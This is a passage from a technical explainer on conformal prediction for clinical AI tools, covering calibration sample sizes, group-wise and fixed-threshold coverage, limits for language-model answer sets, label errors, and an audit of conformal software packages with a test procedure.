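| Threshold | Coverage at α = 0.1 | Error ratio | Coverage at α = 0.05 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 82.5% | 1.75 | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| One for everyone, more calibration cases | 75.0% | 2.5 | 85.0% | 3.0 |
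| Separate for the group | 77.5% | 2.25 | 72.5% | 5.5 |
| Separate for the group, more calibration cases | 90.0% | 1.0 | 95.0% | 1.0 |

With one threshold for everyone, the shortfall was 7.5 percentage points at both error levels, but the error ratio rose from 1.75 to 2.5. However, the group had only 40 test visits, with seven misses where the target permits four at the first error level, and five where it permits two at the second. If the visits were independent, chance alone would produce results at least this bad about 10% and 5% of the time, respectively, even with correct coverage. This group is too small to show how the error ratio changes with α, so the case for a heavy tail depends on the pattern across many groups.

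The last row of the table is the core of Zhong and colleagues' fix. They give each group its own threshold to handle the heavy tail, and find more calibration cases for setting that threshold. They divide the patients into ten parts and train a model for each part on other patients, so that every patient gets a score from a model that was not trained on their data. They use the scores from nine parts to calibrate the predictions for the tenth. This raised the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to about 78. As a safeguard, they never set a group's threshold below the shared one.

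The repair brought coverage to the target or close to it in 91% of the high-risk groups. The typical interval was 1.2 times as wide as with a single threshold, but the ratio was 2.1 for the CDR-SB group at α = 0.1. A more complex method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès achieved similar coverage but gave wider intervals for the rare, sicker groups.

This repair does not work at very small error levels. A group with 78 calibration visits is large enough for α = 0.05, but α = 0.005 requires 199. Reusing the patients this way also weakens the formal guarantee to average coverage of 1 − 2α, minus a further amount that shrinks as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, that amount could be much larger than an α of 0.005.

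Even at α = 0.05, the repair did not fully succeed for groups that were both rare and heavy-tailed. ADNI participants who carried the high-risk APOE4 gene and scored above 4 on CDR-SB supplied only about 12 calibration visits, and their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target. Zhong and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold cannot solve this, because there are too few data.

### Why no method can promise coverage for each patient

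If smaller groups are better, a guarantee for every patient would be ideal. But no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data, because any new patient might be an exception to every pattern in the calibration set.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could make a weaker guarantee, reaching the target coverage in every group above a certain size, however anyone defines the group, but not for each individual. One way is to run the method at απ. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this means calibrating everyone at 99.5%, which makes the intervals much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better. The guarantee must hold even for groups nobody would think of, such as the patients on whom the model does worst.

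A useful guarantee is possible if the hospital names its groups in advance and the list is not too complex for the amount of data. The groups may overlap. Barber and colleagues describe a method that calculates a threshold for each group a patient belongs to and uses the largest. The hospital can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Only if that assumption is true can coverage for each patient approach the target as the data grow, and even then it is not guaranteed at any given sample size.

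The average guarantee limits how many individual patients can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this limit using the same arithmetic as the α/π bound. At α = 0.005, at most 5% of patients can have an individual miss rate above 10%, and at most 1% can have one above 50%. But the tool could still be certain to miss one patient in 200, and the bound does not identify which patients those would be.

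### How clinical papers misread the average

Some medical papers nevertheless present conformal prediction as a guarantee for each patient. *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a Nature Medicine commentary by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, rightly points out that average accuracy can hide differences between patients. It then recommends conformal prediction as a "rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual", although the standard conformal guarantee is also an average over patients.

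In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman uses this commentary to illustrate a common misconception about the stated 95%. That figure is the success rate over many patients, not the chance that one particular patient's prediction set contains the true outcome. The set does depend on the individual patient's data, and a larger set indicates that the model is less certain.

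The confusion also appears in papers that describe the method correctly elsewhere. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) states the average guarantee, then adds that the method provides "a confidence bound for each patient". *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes an imaginary patient, John Smith, who receives the set {B, D} at the 95% level, and interprets this as a 95% probability that he has disease B or D. The probability could be far lower if he belongs to a group for which the tool works badly.

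A study of multiple sclerosis shows how uneven the errors can be. Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) built a tool that distinguishes an earlier stage of the disease from a later one at each hospital visit, and they report it in *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*. They describe its 93% confidence as applying "at the individual patient level". Over 28,323 test visits by 3,595 patients, 7.3% of the prediction sets were wrong, close to the permitted 7%.

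But 118 patients accounted for 57% of the visits at which the tool wrongly chose the later stage, and 40 patients accounted for 55% of the opposite errors. Together, these two groups made up about 4% of the patients. Some of these errors may be the doctors' rather than the tool's, because doctors often recognise the later stage years after it begins. For most of the 118 patients, the tool detected the change before the official diagnosis. Even so, a patient in either group could not rely on a 7% error rate.

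Hullman also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing conformal prediction because its simplest version guarantees only an average. Group-wise calibration gives a guarantee for each group that a hospital names, if the group has enough calibration cases. With enough cases from patients who have the condition, the hospital could tell its radiologists that the tool is designed to miss, on average, at most five in every 1,000 such patients.

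## Checking that the data and the software can deliver the level

A hospital can check whether its data support an error level before calibrating, because the main limits follow from simple arithmetic. It also has to check the software, since some programs return a precise-looking threshold that the data do not justify.

### The minimum number of calibration cases

The rank rule gives a finite threshold only if (n + 1)α is at least 1. The calibration set therefore needs

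n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The table applies this to the X-ray tool, which needs calibration cases from patients with the condition. These patients make up 3% of all patients, or 600 a year.

| Error level α | Minimum calibration cases | X-rays needed to find them | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 300 | Under a week |
| 0.05 | 19 | 630 | 12 days |
| 0.01 | 99 | 3,300 | 2 months |
| 0.005 | 199 | 6,630 | 4 months |
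| 0.001 | 999 | 33,300 | 20 months |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 333,300 | 17 years |

The hospital has only 120 sick patients. If it set the threshold at the largest of their scores, the average miss rate would be 0.83%, or five missed patients a year instead of three. The simplest remedy is to wait for 79 more sick patients, which would take about seven weeks at 600 a year, although confirming their diagnoses may take longer. At α = 0.0001, waiting would take too long. The hospital would need either data from other hospitals, whose patients may differ from its own, or an assumption about the distribution of high scores.

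Only independent cases count towards n. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal methods on chest X-ray reports written by a language model. Its data contained 3,269 imaging studies but only 293 patients. Several studies of one patient tend to resemble each other, which violates exchangeability, so the paper used only each patient's first study. The minimum error level was therefore 1/294, or 0.34%, rather than the 1/3,270, or 0.03%, that counting every study would have suggested.

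A calibration set of the minimum size secures only the average guarantee, and the resulting sets may still be too large to use.

### The same limit for an average loss

Some tools produce outputs that are partly right. A tool that marks lesions on a scan may find nine of a patient's ten lesions, and counting this as a complete miss would be too strict. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss with a loss, such as the share of a patient's lesions that the tool overlooks. Their method chooses the lowest threshold at which

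(total loss over the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss for one case. The added B stands for the new patient, whose loss is still unknown and could be that large. The average loss for new patients is then at most α.

Even if the tool makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the left side is still B/(n + 1), so the method cannot certify an average loss below that. When the loss is a share, B is 1, and the minimum sizes in the table apply unchanged. A share is the usual choice of loss for outlining organs or tumours in medical images, as in *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026).

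The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the rule in a different form, in which the average calibration loss must be at most α − (1 − α)/n. With 120 patients and α = 0.005, this limit is −0.0033. No tool can meet it, because the share of missed lesions cannot be negative.

If the loss is the number of missed lesions and a patient can have up to ten, B is 10. Certifying an average of 0.005 missed lesions per patient then takes at least 10/0.005 − 1 = 1,999 patients.

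Just above the limit, the method leaves almost no room for error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested it on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. The model missed an average of 9.9% of polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data. At α = 0.1, the losses on the calibration images may add up to at most 1,001 × 0.1 − 1 = 99.1. At α = 0.001, they may add up to only 0.001. Missing 0.1% of a single polyp would reach that total, so the tool would have to mark most of every image.

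The loss must also never increase as the threshold rises. Without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B. An average loss of 0.5% can mean that the tool finds every lesion in 199 patients and none in the 200th. A hospital that cares about complete failures should therefore still limit misses directly.

If no threshold qualifies, the method uses its most cautious setting. For a lesion tool, this means marking the whole image, which misses nothing. The guarantee requires this setting to have a loss of at most α for every patient. Models that write free text often have no such setting.

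### When none of the candidate answers is right

The X-ray tool can always fall back on {present, absent}, but a language model that answers in its own words cannot list every possible answer. Developers usually let it generate a fixed number of answers, perhaps 20, and use the threshold to decide which to keep. If all 20 are wrong, the set will miss the right answer whatever the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) notes that every such system therefore has a minimum achievable error rate.

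Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, split the miss rate into two parts. If the model generates no right answer for a share β of questions, and the threshold removes all the right answers for a share s of the others, then

miss rate = β + (1 − β)s.

Calibration can reduce s but not β. Hu and colleagues measured β for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on trivia questions. They scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference answer, on a scale up to 1, and counted it as right if the score was high enough.

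| Required similarity | β with 5 answers | β with 10 answers | β with 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| 0.6 | 4.86% | 3.40% | 2.35% |
| 0.7 | 13.49% | 10.06% | 7.57% |

With 20 answers and the most lenient criterion, an α of 0.005 leaves only 0.06 percentage points for errors caused by the threshold. With the strictest criterion, the smallest achievable miss rate is 15 times α. The definition of a right answer therefore matters as much as the number of answers, and a developer could meet almost any target by loosening that definition.

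In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in six question sets, two of them medical. With five models and 20 answers per question, coverage usually fell short when α was below the minimum and was on target above it. Generating more answers lowered the minimum, but each extra answer helped less than the one before.

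Their formula for the minimum is slightly too low. It divides the number of calibration questions without a right answer by n + 1, so if there are no such questions, the minimum is zero. The version by Hu and colleagues adds one more failure for the new question:

estimated minimum = (calibration questions without a right answer + 1) / (n + 1).

With 120 calibration questions and no failures, this gives 1/121, the same limit as before. The difference barely matters at α = 0.1 but is decisive at 0.005.

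For hard factual questions, β can be very large. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) generated 50 answers per question with three small models on six collections of questions, and aimed for 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, coverage was exactly the share of questions with at least one right answer. Coverage ranged from 21% to 94% and reached the target in only two combinations. Stronger models have lower limits, but size alone may not help much. When Azizi replaced a model with one four times as large from the same family, the share of questions with a right answer rose only from 61% to 66%.

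Some methods discard calibration questions for which the model generated no right answer, which hides the problem. The guarantee then applies only to questions for which the model generates a right answer, and a user cannot tell which questions those are. If the model has no right answer for 10% of questions and the threshold achieves α = 0.005 on the rest, the overall miss rate is about 10.4%, or 21 times α. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) keeps these questions in the calibration set for this reason.

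A more honest option is to let the set include "none of these", which would send the case to a person. Azizi tested a detector that adds this label when the right answer seems to be missing. Coverage rose to 92%, counting the label as correct when no candidate was right. But the detector added the label to 46% of questions, and for 43% of those the right answer was among the candidates. At α = 0.005, the detector would have to catch nearly every question with no right candidate, which would probably mean referring far more cases.

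For chest X-rays, Kontogeorgis and colleagues had a medical language model write ten reports per patient, and radiologists found 39% of the reports acceptable. They then calibrated four methods on the radiologists' judgements for 77 patients at α = 0.3, which is 60 times the hospital's error level. Only one method produced a usable threshold in all 100 random splits of the data. On average, it kept 8.6 of the ten reports and reached 73% coverage. The other three produced a usable threshold in 31, six and three splits. A hospital that replaced its two-answer tool with a report writer would therefore have to give up its 0.5% limit or have a radiologist read every X-ray.

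### Errors in the reference diagnoses

Calibration compares the tool's output with recorded diagnoses, some of which may be wrong. Collecting more cases does not reduce the share that are wrong, ε. If the prediction sets miss the recorded diagnosis in at most a share α of cases, they can miss the true one in up to α + ε. With ε at 1%, this limit is 11% instead of 10% when α = 0.1, but 1.5% instead of 0.5% when α = 0.005, which is three times the permitted error rate.

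For the X-ray tool, the effect of a labeling error depends on its direction. If the records list a healthy patient as sick, the tool will usually detect no sign of the condition and give "present" a very high score. With 199 patients listed as sick, the threshold is the largest score, so one such record can raise it enough to put "present" in almost every set. In a larger calibration set, this happens once more than about 0.5% of the patients listed as sick are healthy, because only about that share of the scores can lie above the threshold.

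If the records list a sick patient as healthy, the patient is missing from the calibration set for sick patients. The condition may have been hard to see on the X-ray, in which case the tool is likely to miss it too. Suppose the records list 1% of sick patients as healthy and the tool misses every one of them. Even if it misses only 0.5% of the other sick patients, its true miss rate is about 1.5%, three times the 0.5% limit. A test against the same records would not reveal the extra misses.

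Reference data can be very unreliable. In a study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, two radiologists compared the original reports for 97 patients with the images and judged 30 of the reports (31%) clinically unacceptable. The error rate for a single diagnosis is probably much lower, because a report failed if it had a relevant mistake or omission in any of 12 categories. The 97 patients were also those the radiologists had time to review, not a random sample. Still, an error rate of one in 200 would undermine an α of 0.005.

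Labels that a program extracts from reports add further errors. CheXbert, one such program, is commonly used to judge generated X-ray reports. In this study, the reports that best matched the reference according to CheXbert were no more acceptable to the radiologists than the rest. A guarantee calibrated on such labels covers only agreement with the labels, so the hospital has to check separately how well the labels match the truth.

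The hospital should have experts recheck the sick patients with the highest scores, since those scores determine the threshold. The experts should review other patients too, without seeing any scores, so that they are not tempted to explain away the tool's failures. Finding sick patients among those listed as healthy is harder. If the records overlook 1% of sick patients, a random sample of 3,000 apparently healthy patients contains only about one of them. Later evidence, such as CT scans or readmissions in the following weeks, is a better way to find them than random sampling.

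### What an audit of thirteen packages found

Even with enough accurate data, the software can choose the wrong threshold. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen Python and R packages in November 2026. The paper also introduces Manokhin's own competing package, so Manokhin has an interest in finding faults in the others. But the faults are easy to check, because Manokhin published short scripts that reproduce them using only the package concerned.

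The basic split conformal routines of the four main libraries (MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP) reached their target in every coverage test. Manokhin found about thirty faults elsewhere, in optional settings, newer modules and forecasting methods. Fifteen of them lower coverage or weaken a risk bound without an error message or warning.

Most of the coverage tests used a 90% target, and the main test of thresholds went no lower than α = 0.01. Passing this audit is therefore weak evidence about α = 0.005 or 0.001, where several of the faults are more serious.

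**The largest score in place of an unbounded set.** With too few calibration cases, a correct program either returns an unbounded set, as crepes and TorchCP do, or stops, as MAPIE does. The forecasting library Darts instead uses the largest score without a warning. With three calibration cases and a 90% target, its coverage was 75%, as the n/(n + 1) law predicts. With the hospital's 120 sick patients, the same fault would give an error ratio of 1.7 at α = 0.005 and 8.3 at α = 0.001.

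**The uncorrected quantile.** Two other forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, use the ordinary 90th percentile of past errors. By default they calculate it from only two errors, and their 90% intervals cover 63% to 65% of outcomes.

The size of this error is easy to derive for scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The j-th smallest of n such scores is j/(n + 1) on average. The usual percentile function interpolates between neighbouring scores and takes the value at position 1 + (n − 1)(1 − α). Its average miss rate is therefore

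(1 + (n − 1)α) / (n + 1).

At the minimum calibration size, n = 1/α − 1, this rate is 2α(1 − α), which is just under twice the permitted rate when α is small. This happens because the correct threshold is the largest score, while the ordinary percentile is barely above the second-largest. With 199 cases and α = 0.005, the percentile is only 1% of the way from the second-largest score to the largest. The table shows how the error shrinks as the calibration set grows, for α = 0.005.

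| Calibration cases | (n + 1)α | Average miss rate, correct rule | Average miss rate, uncorrected | Error ratio, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.6 | 0% (unbounded set) | 1.32% | 2.6 |
| 199 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.00% | 2.0 |
| 399 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.5 |
| 999 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| 3,999 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.52% | 1.05 |

The relative excess is roughly 1/((n + 1)α), so it depends on the number of scores expected beyond the threshold, not on n alone. With 999 calibration cases, the fault would be hard to notice at α = 0.1, where the miss rate would be 10.1%, but at α = 0.001 it would double the miss rate to 0.2%.

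Manokhin found this doubling in real data too. With ten past errors, statsforecast gave 90% intervals that missed 18% to 21% of outcomes in data on daily births in the United States, the flow of a Canadian river and electricity demand in Australia.

**Clipped levels in online methods.** Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its error level after every outcome. In the standard version, each miss lowers the working level by γ(1 − α) and each success raises it by γα, where α is the target error level and γ is a step size the user chooses. If the working level falls below zero, the method returns unbounded sets until the level recovers. This keeps the long-run miss rate near α even if the data change.

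MAPIE does not let the level fall below zero, and TorchCP does not let it fall below 1/(n + 1), so TorchCP never returns an unbounded set. A miss near either limit therefore lowers the level by less than it should. At a target of 10%, MAPIE missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes in three drifting series, where the theory permits at most 10.6%. On data without drift it missed 10.1%, so an ordinary test would not find the fault.

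When α is small, the working level starts close to zero. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it takes about ten misses in quick succession to reach zero. With the same γ and α = 0.005, the first miss should take the level from 0.005 to about −0.005, but a program that stops at zero makes only half of that correction.

**Rounding errors in the rank.** Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so rounding a calculated rank to a whole number can shift it by one. With nine cases and a 90% target, the crepes package calculates a rank just under 1, rounds it down to 0 and returns an unbounded interval, although the largest score (rank 1) would be a valid threshold. Manokhin tested six packages and found that crepes set the threshold one rank too high in 40 of the 1,240 combinations of sample size and error level. None of the six set it too low.

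This type of error occurs when (n + 1)α is a whole number, which includes the minimum sizes of 99, 199 and 999 that a careful user would aim for. At these sizes, a rank that is one too high makes every set unbounded, and a rank that is one too low doubles the miss rate. Programmers can avoid the problem by calculating the rank as n + 1 − ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, with α stored as a fraction such as 5/1,000.

Some of the worst failures were unrelated to the rank. In two of PUNCC's classification methods, a prediction set could not contain more answers than the request had cases. At a 90% target, coverage was 89% with five cases per request but 45% with one. A developer who tests thousands of X-rays in one batch would miss this fault, while a hospital that sends them one at a time would never get the set {present, absent}.

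One option in TorchCP scored the model's top answer differently in calibration and in prediction. This fault reduced coverage more for more accurate models. Coverage fell to 36% for a model that was right 82% of the time, and to zero for one that was right 93% of the time.

### A test procedure

The hospital can find these faults in an afternoon by running tests on artificial data. The tests should use the hospital's real error level and a tolerance small enough for that level. The package conformal-tights, for example, passes its own coverage test if it reaches 97% of the requested level. With a target of 99.5%, it would pass with coverage of 96.5%, which means seven times the permitted misses.

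1. **Check the rank.** Calibrate on the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, for example with a model that always predicts zero. (For a classifier, which needs probabilities, divide the scores by 1,000.) The threshold that comes back identifies the fault. For α = 0.005:

| Calibration cases | Correct threshold | If the program falls back on the largest score | If the quantile is uncorrected | If the rank is one too high |
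|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | Unbounded or refusal | 198 | 197.015 | Unbounded |
| 199 | 199 | 199 | 198.01 | Unbounded |
| 399 | 398 | 398 | 397.01 | 399 |

2. **Compare calibration with prediction.** Request prediction sets for the calibration cases themselves, using the hospital's own model. With 399 cases and no ties, exactly 398 sets should contain the true answer. Any other number means that the program scores cases differently in the two steps. (Methods that add random numbers to the scores need a simulation instead.)

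3. **Vary the request.** Send the same 1,000 cases singly, in pairs and all together, and then in a different order. Each case should always get the same set.

4. **Include an empty group.** If the tool sets separate thresholds, send a case from a group with no calibration cases. The result should be an unbounded set or an error message. In the audit, crepes returned an interval from 0 to 0 without a warning.

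5. **Measure the miss rate.** Draw 199 uniform scores between 0 and 1, calibrate, and record 1 minus the threshold, which is the exact miss rate for that calibration. The average over 1,000 repetitions should be between about 0.47% and 0.53%. An uncorrected quantile gives about 1%. If the software also estimates how difficult each case is, run the whole program on simulated patients and count the misses among new ones, because crepes and TorchCP both have options that let a calibration case influence its own difficulty estimate. Record the share of unbounded sets as well, since they can make coverage look perfect.

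6. **Force a miss.** For an online method with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.01, start with at least 199 calibration cases and feed in one outcome that lies outside its set. The working level should fall from 0.005 to about −0.005, and the next set should be unbounded. If the level stops at zero or at a small positive number, the program clips it.

The hospital should run the tests on the exact version it will use and repeat them after every update. Manokhin's results apply only to the releases current in late November 2026, and later versions may have fixed these faults or introduced others.

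## Setting the threshold for a system that is calibrated once

A hospital calibrates once, so its patients depend less on the average guarantee than on fixed-threshold coverage, the coverage of the one threshold in use. Statisticians also call this calibration-conditional or training-conditional coverage. The hospital can't observe its value when it calibrates, but it can calculate how far that value is likely to be from the target.

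### How far one calibration can be from the target

Every score has a corresponding miss rate: the share of new cases whose true answer scores higher. If the hospital put its threshold at that score, this would be the tool's miss rate. For a random calibration case, the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however good or bad the model is, as long as no two scores are equal. So n independent calibration cases amount to n random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the l-th largest score, where

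l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Its miss rate is therefore the l-th smallest of the n random numbers.

That number follows a Beta distribution, from a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Vovk first applied this result to conformal prediction in 2012. With the threshold fixed, coverage follows Beta(n + 1 − l, l) and the miss rate follows Beta(l, n + 1 − l). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a deployed system's coverage as one draw from its Beta distribution, with the average guarantee controlling only the mean of that distribution.

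The spread matters most in relation to the miss rate itself. The standard deviation of the miss rate, divided by its mean, is

√((n + 1 − l) / (l(n + 2))) ≈ 1/√(nα).

The table applies the law to 1,000 calibration cases.

| Error level α | l | Standard deviation of the miss rate, percentage points | Standard deviation relative to the mean | Error ratio in the middle 90% of calibrations | Calibrations with over twice the permitted misses |
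|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.85 to 1.16 | Almost none |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 0.54 to 1.57 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.22 | 45% | 0.39 to 1.83 | 2.9% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.05 to 2.99 | 13.5% |

In percentage points, the threshold seems to become more precise as α shrinks. Relative to the permitted errors, it becomes much less precise.

Angelopoulos and Bates advise that 1,000 calibration cases are "sufficient for most purposes". This advice is sound at α = 0.1, the level they base it on, where 1,000 cases typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. At α = 0.001, the same number of cases can easily give a miss rate that is a third of the permitted rate or three times it. Matching the relative precision that 1,000 cases give at α = 0.1 would take about 100,000 cases.

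The smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold is also the least reliable. With n = 99 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the largest score. Its miss rate exceeds 1% only if none of the 99 scores is in the top 1% of the population's scores, which has probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The miss rate exceeds twice the target in 14% of calibrations (0.98⁹⁹) and three times the target in 5% (0.97⁹⁹). The average miss rate is still exactly 1%, because many other calibrations have miss rates far below that.

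The same odds would apply to the X-ray tool if the hospital waited until it had 199 sick patients, the minimum for α = 0.005. The number of misses in a year would then depend on chance in both the threshold and the patients who arrive. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a limited number of new cases follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta. With a threshold from 199 patients, the chance of six or more misses in the first year is 18%, compared with about 8% if the true miss rate were exactly 0.5%. The chance of ten or more misses is about 6%, compared with 0.1%. Chance variation among patients tends to even out over later years, but a threshold that is too lax by chance keeps the miss rate high until somebody replaces it.

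### When the Beta law applies

Unlike ties between scores, dependence between calibration cases is harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but this law needs independent cases. If the cases are dependent, the calibration scores can be unrepresentative as a group, however many there are.

Suppose a hospital calibrates at α = 0.01 on 1,000 images, four near-identical ones from each of 250 patients. The threshold is the tenth-largest score, which belongs to the patient with the third-highest score, so the miss rate follows Beta(3, 248). Its mean is 1.2%, compared with 1% for 1,000 independent images, and the chance that it exceeds twice the target rises from 0.5% to 12%. Ramos and colleagues distinguish this dependence, which alters the distribution of the threshold, from a change in the new cases, which alters the coverage that a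 given threshold provides.

The law is also specific to split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) noted that no comparable finite-sample result was known for other distribution-free methods. For full conformal prediction, no such result can hold in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score that, given enough data, gives zero coverage in a fraction of calibrations close to α. The average guarantee still holds because coverage in the other calibrations is high enough to compensate.

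### An experiment with small calibration sets

Kladny and colleagues showed the spread with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They trained the model on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They formed many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images from one part and measured the coverage of each resulting threshold on the other.

At a 90% target, 19% of the ten-image calibrations gave less than 85% coverage, almost exactly as the Beta law predicts. With ten images, the threshold is the largest score, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The law gives 11% for 50 images and 1.5% for 200. In the experiment, the shortfall had disappeared at 200 images.

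With 200 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a hospital can be 95% confident that a fixed threshold gives at least 86% coverage, which many users would accept. Kladny and colleagues conclude that such guarantees are useful only with very large calibration sets, which is too pessimistic for this α. At α = 0.005, however, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is at most 1.5%, three times the target.

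### Does the average matter across many hospitals?

Kladny and colleagues write the guarantee as an average over many calibration sets, with many new patients for each, and object that no clinic recalibrates that often. A defender of the average guarantee could reply that the calibration sets could come from different hospitals instead of repeated calibrations at one.

Suppose 100 hospitals of similar size each calibrate the same tool at α = 0.01, using 99 of their own sick patients. Together they would miss about 1% of sick patients, and a manufacturer or health ministry could fairly quote that figure. But about 14 of the hospitals would each miss more than 2%, twice the target, and their patients would not benefit from the lower miss rates elsewhere. These 14 hospitals would account for about 40% of all the misses.

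The average also holds only if every hospital keeps the tool. If the 50 hospitals with the highest thresholds dropped it because its sets were too large, the remaining 50 would miss about 1.7% of their sick patients on average. If the manufacturer calibrated once and shipped the same threshold to everyone, there would be no averaging, because one unlucky calibration would affect all 100 hospitals.

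So the reply is reasonable for someone responsible for the total across many separate calibrations, but it does not help a hospital that has promised to miss at most 0.5% of its own patients.

### Choosing a threshold with a stated confidence

That hospital can ask for a different guarantee: that the miss rate of its one threshold is at most α, with confidence 1 − δ. Here δ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration, for example 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

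1. Choose α and δ before looking at any calibration scores.
2. Count the independent calibration cases, n.
3. Find the largest whole number u for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α has at most a probability δ of being below u.
4. Use the u-th largest score as the threshold. If even u = 1 fails the condition in step 3, return unbounded sets.

The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of the population exceeds. The u-th largest calibration score is too low only if fewer than u of the n calibration cases exceed the ideal threshold. The number of cases that exceed it follows a binomial distribution, so step 3 keeps the probability of setting the threshold too low at or below δ.

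With n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten calibration cases exceed the ideal threshold on average. The probability of fewer than five is 2.9%, which is below δ, and the probability of fewer than six is 6.6%, which is above it, so u is 5. The hospital therefore uses the fifth-largest score as its threshold instead of the tenth-largest. Five of the 1,001 possible ranks for a new score are above that threshold, so the average miss rate is about 0.5%, half the nominal level. The hospital accepts larger prediction sets in return for protection against an unlucky calibration.

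The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score, which is sufficient if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this requires at least 299 calibration cases at α = 0.01 and 2,995 at α = 0.001, about three times the minimum for the average guarantee. The same formula gives the sample sizes for testing a finished system.

With its 120 sick patients, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the tool misses at most 2.5% of such patients. A 2.5% miss rate would mean 15 missed patients a year, five times the limit. The table shows what the hospital would need to lower this bound to 0.5%, assuming it finds 600 sick patients a year.

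| Sick patients for calibration | Time to collect them | Threshold | Average miss rate | Average misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 12 months | Largest score | 0.17% | 1.0 |
| 947 | 19 months | Second-largest | 0.21% | 1.3 |
| About 1,830 | 3 years | Fifth-largest | 0.27% | 1.6 |
| About 3,140 | 5 years | Tenth-largest | 0.32% | 1.9 |

The hospital already has 120 of these patients, so it could collect enough for the first row in about ten months. It would then have to aim for a third of the permitted miss rate to be confident of staying within the limit. More data would allow a lower threshold and smaller sets, but even with five years of patients, the average miss rate would be well below 0.5%.

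Some simpler formulas call for far more cases than necessary when α is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the bound e^(−2nΔ²) for the probability that coverage is at least Δ below its nominal level. Because this bound does not account for the spread shrinking with α, a hospital that relied on it would need about 60,000 sick patients for α = 0.005 and 95% confidence, a hundred times as many as the exact calculation requires. The gap is smaller at α = 0.1, where the bound requires about 170 cases and the exact calculation requires 29.

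Zwart calls the exact version the small-sample beta correction. In a simulation, Zwart compared it with two alternatives, using 100 calibration cases per run with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and counted how often more than 10% of the next 100 cases were misses. This happened in 41% of runs with the standard threshold and 9.6% with the correction. It happened in 0.04% of runs with a threshold based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, another bound that does not adapt to α.

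The 9.6% includes chance variation among the 100 new cases. The binomial rule sets the corrected threshold at the sixth-largest score, whose true miss rate exceeds 10% in only 5.8% of calibrations. The 0.04% is not an advantage either, because it comes from a threshold far higher than the user asked for.

Zwart also measured set size on the twelve toxicity tests in Tox21, where a set can contain at most two labels. At α = 0.1, the average set had 1.41 labels with the standard threshold, 1.54 with the correction and 1.78 with the cruder bound. The correction is likely to enlarge sets more at very small error levels, where the corrected threshold is further out in a sparse tail.

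The same need arises in engineering. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider models that replace slow simulations in aircraft design. An engineer may need to know a model's error for one region of the aircraft, where the simulations have supplied few data points. They also propose a guarantee for the coverage of a single calibrated predictor, and show that it approaches the standard guarantee as the calibration set grows. They have published software for their method, and SSBC's *Theory and Deployment Guide* documents the software for Zwart's correction.

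### Why certified systems can fail more often than δ

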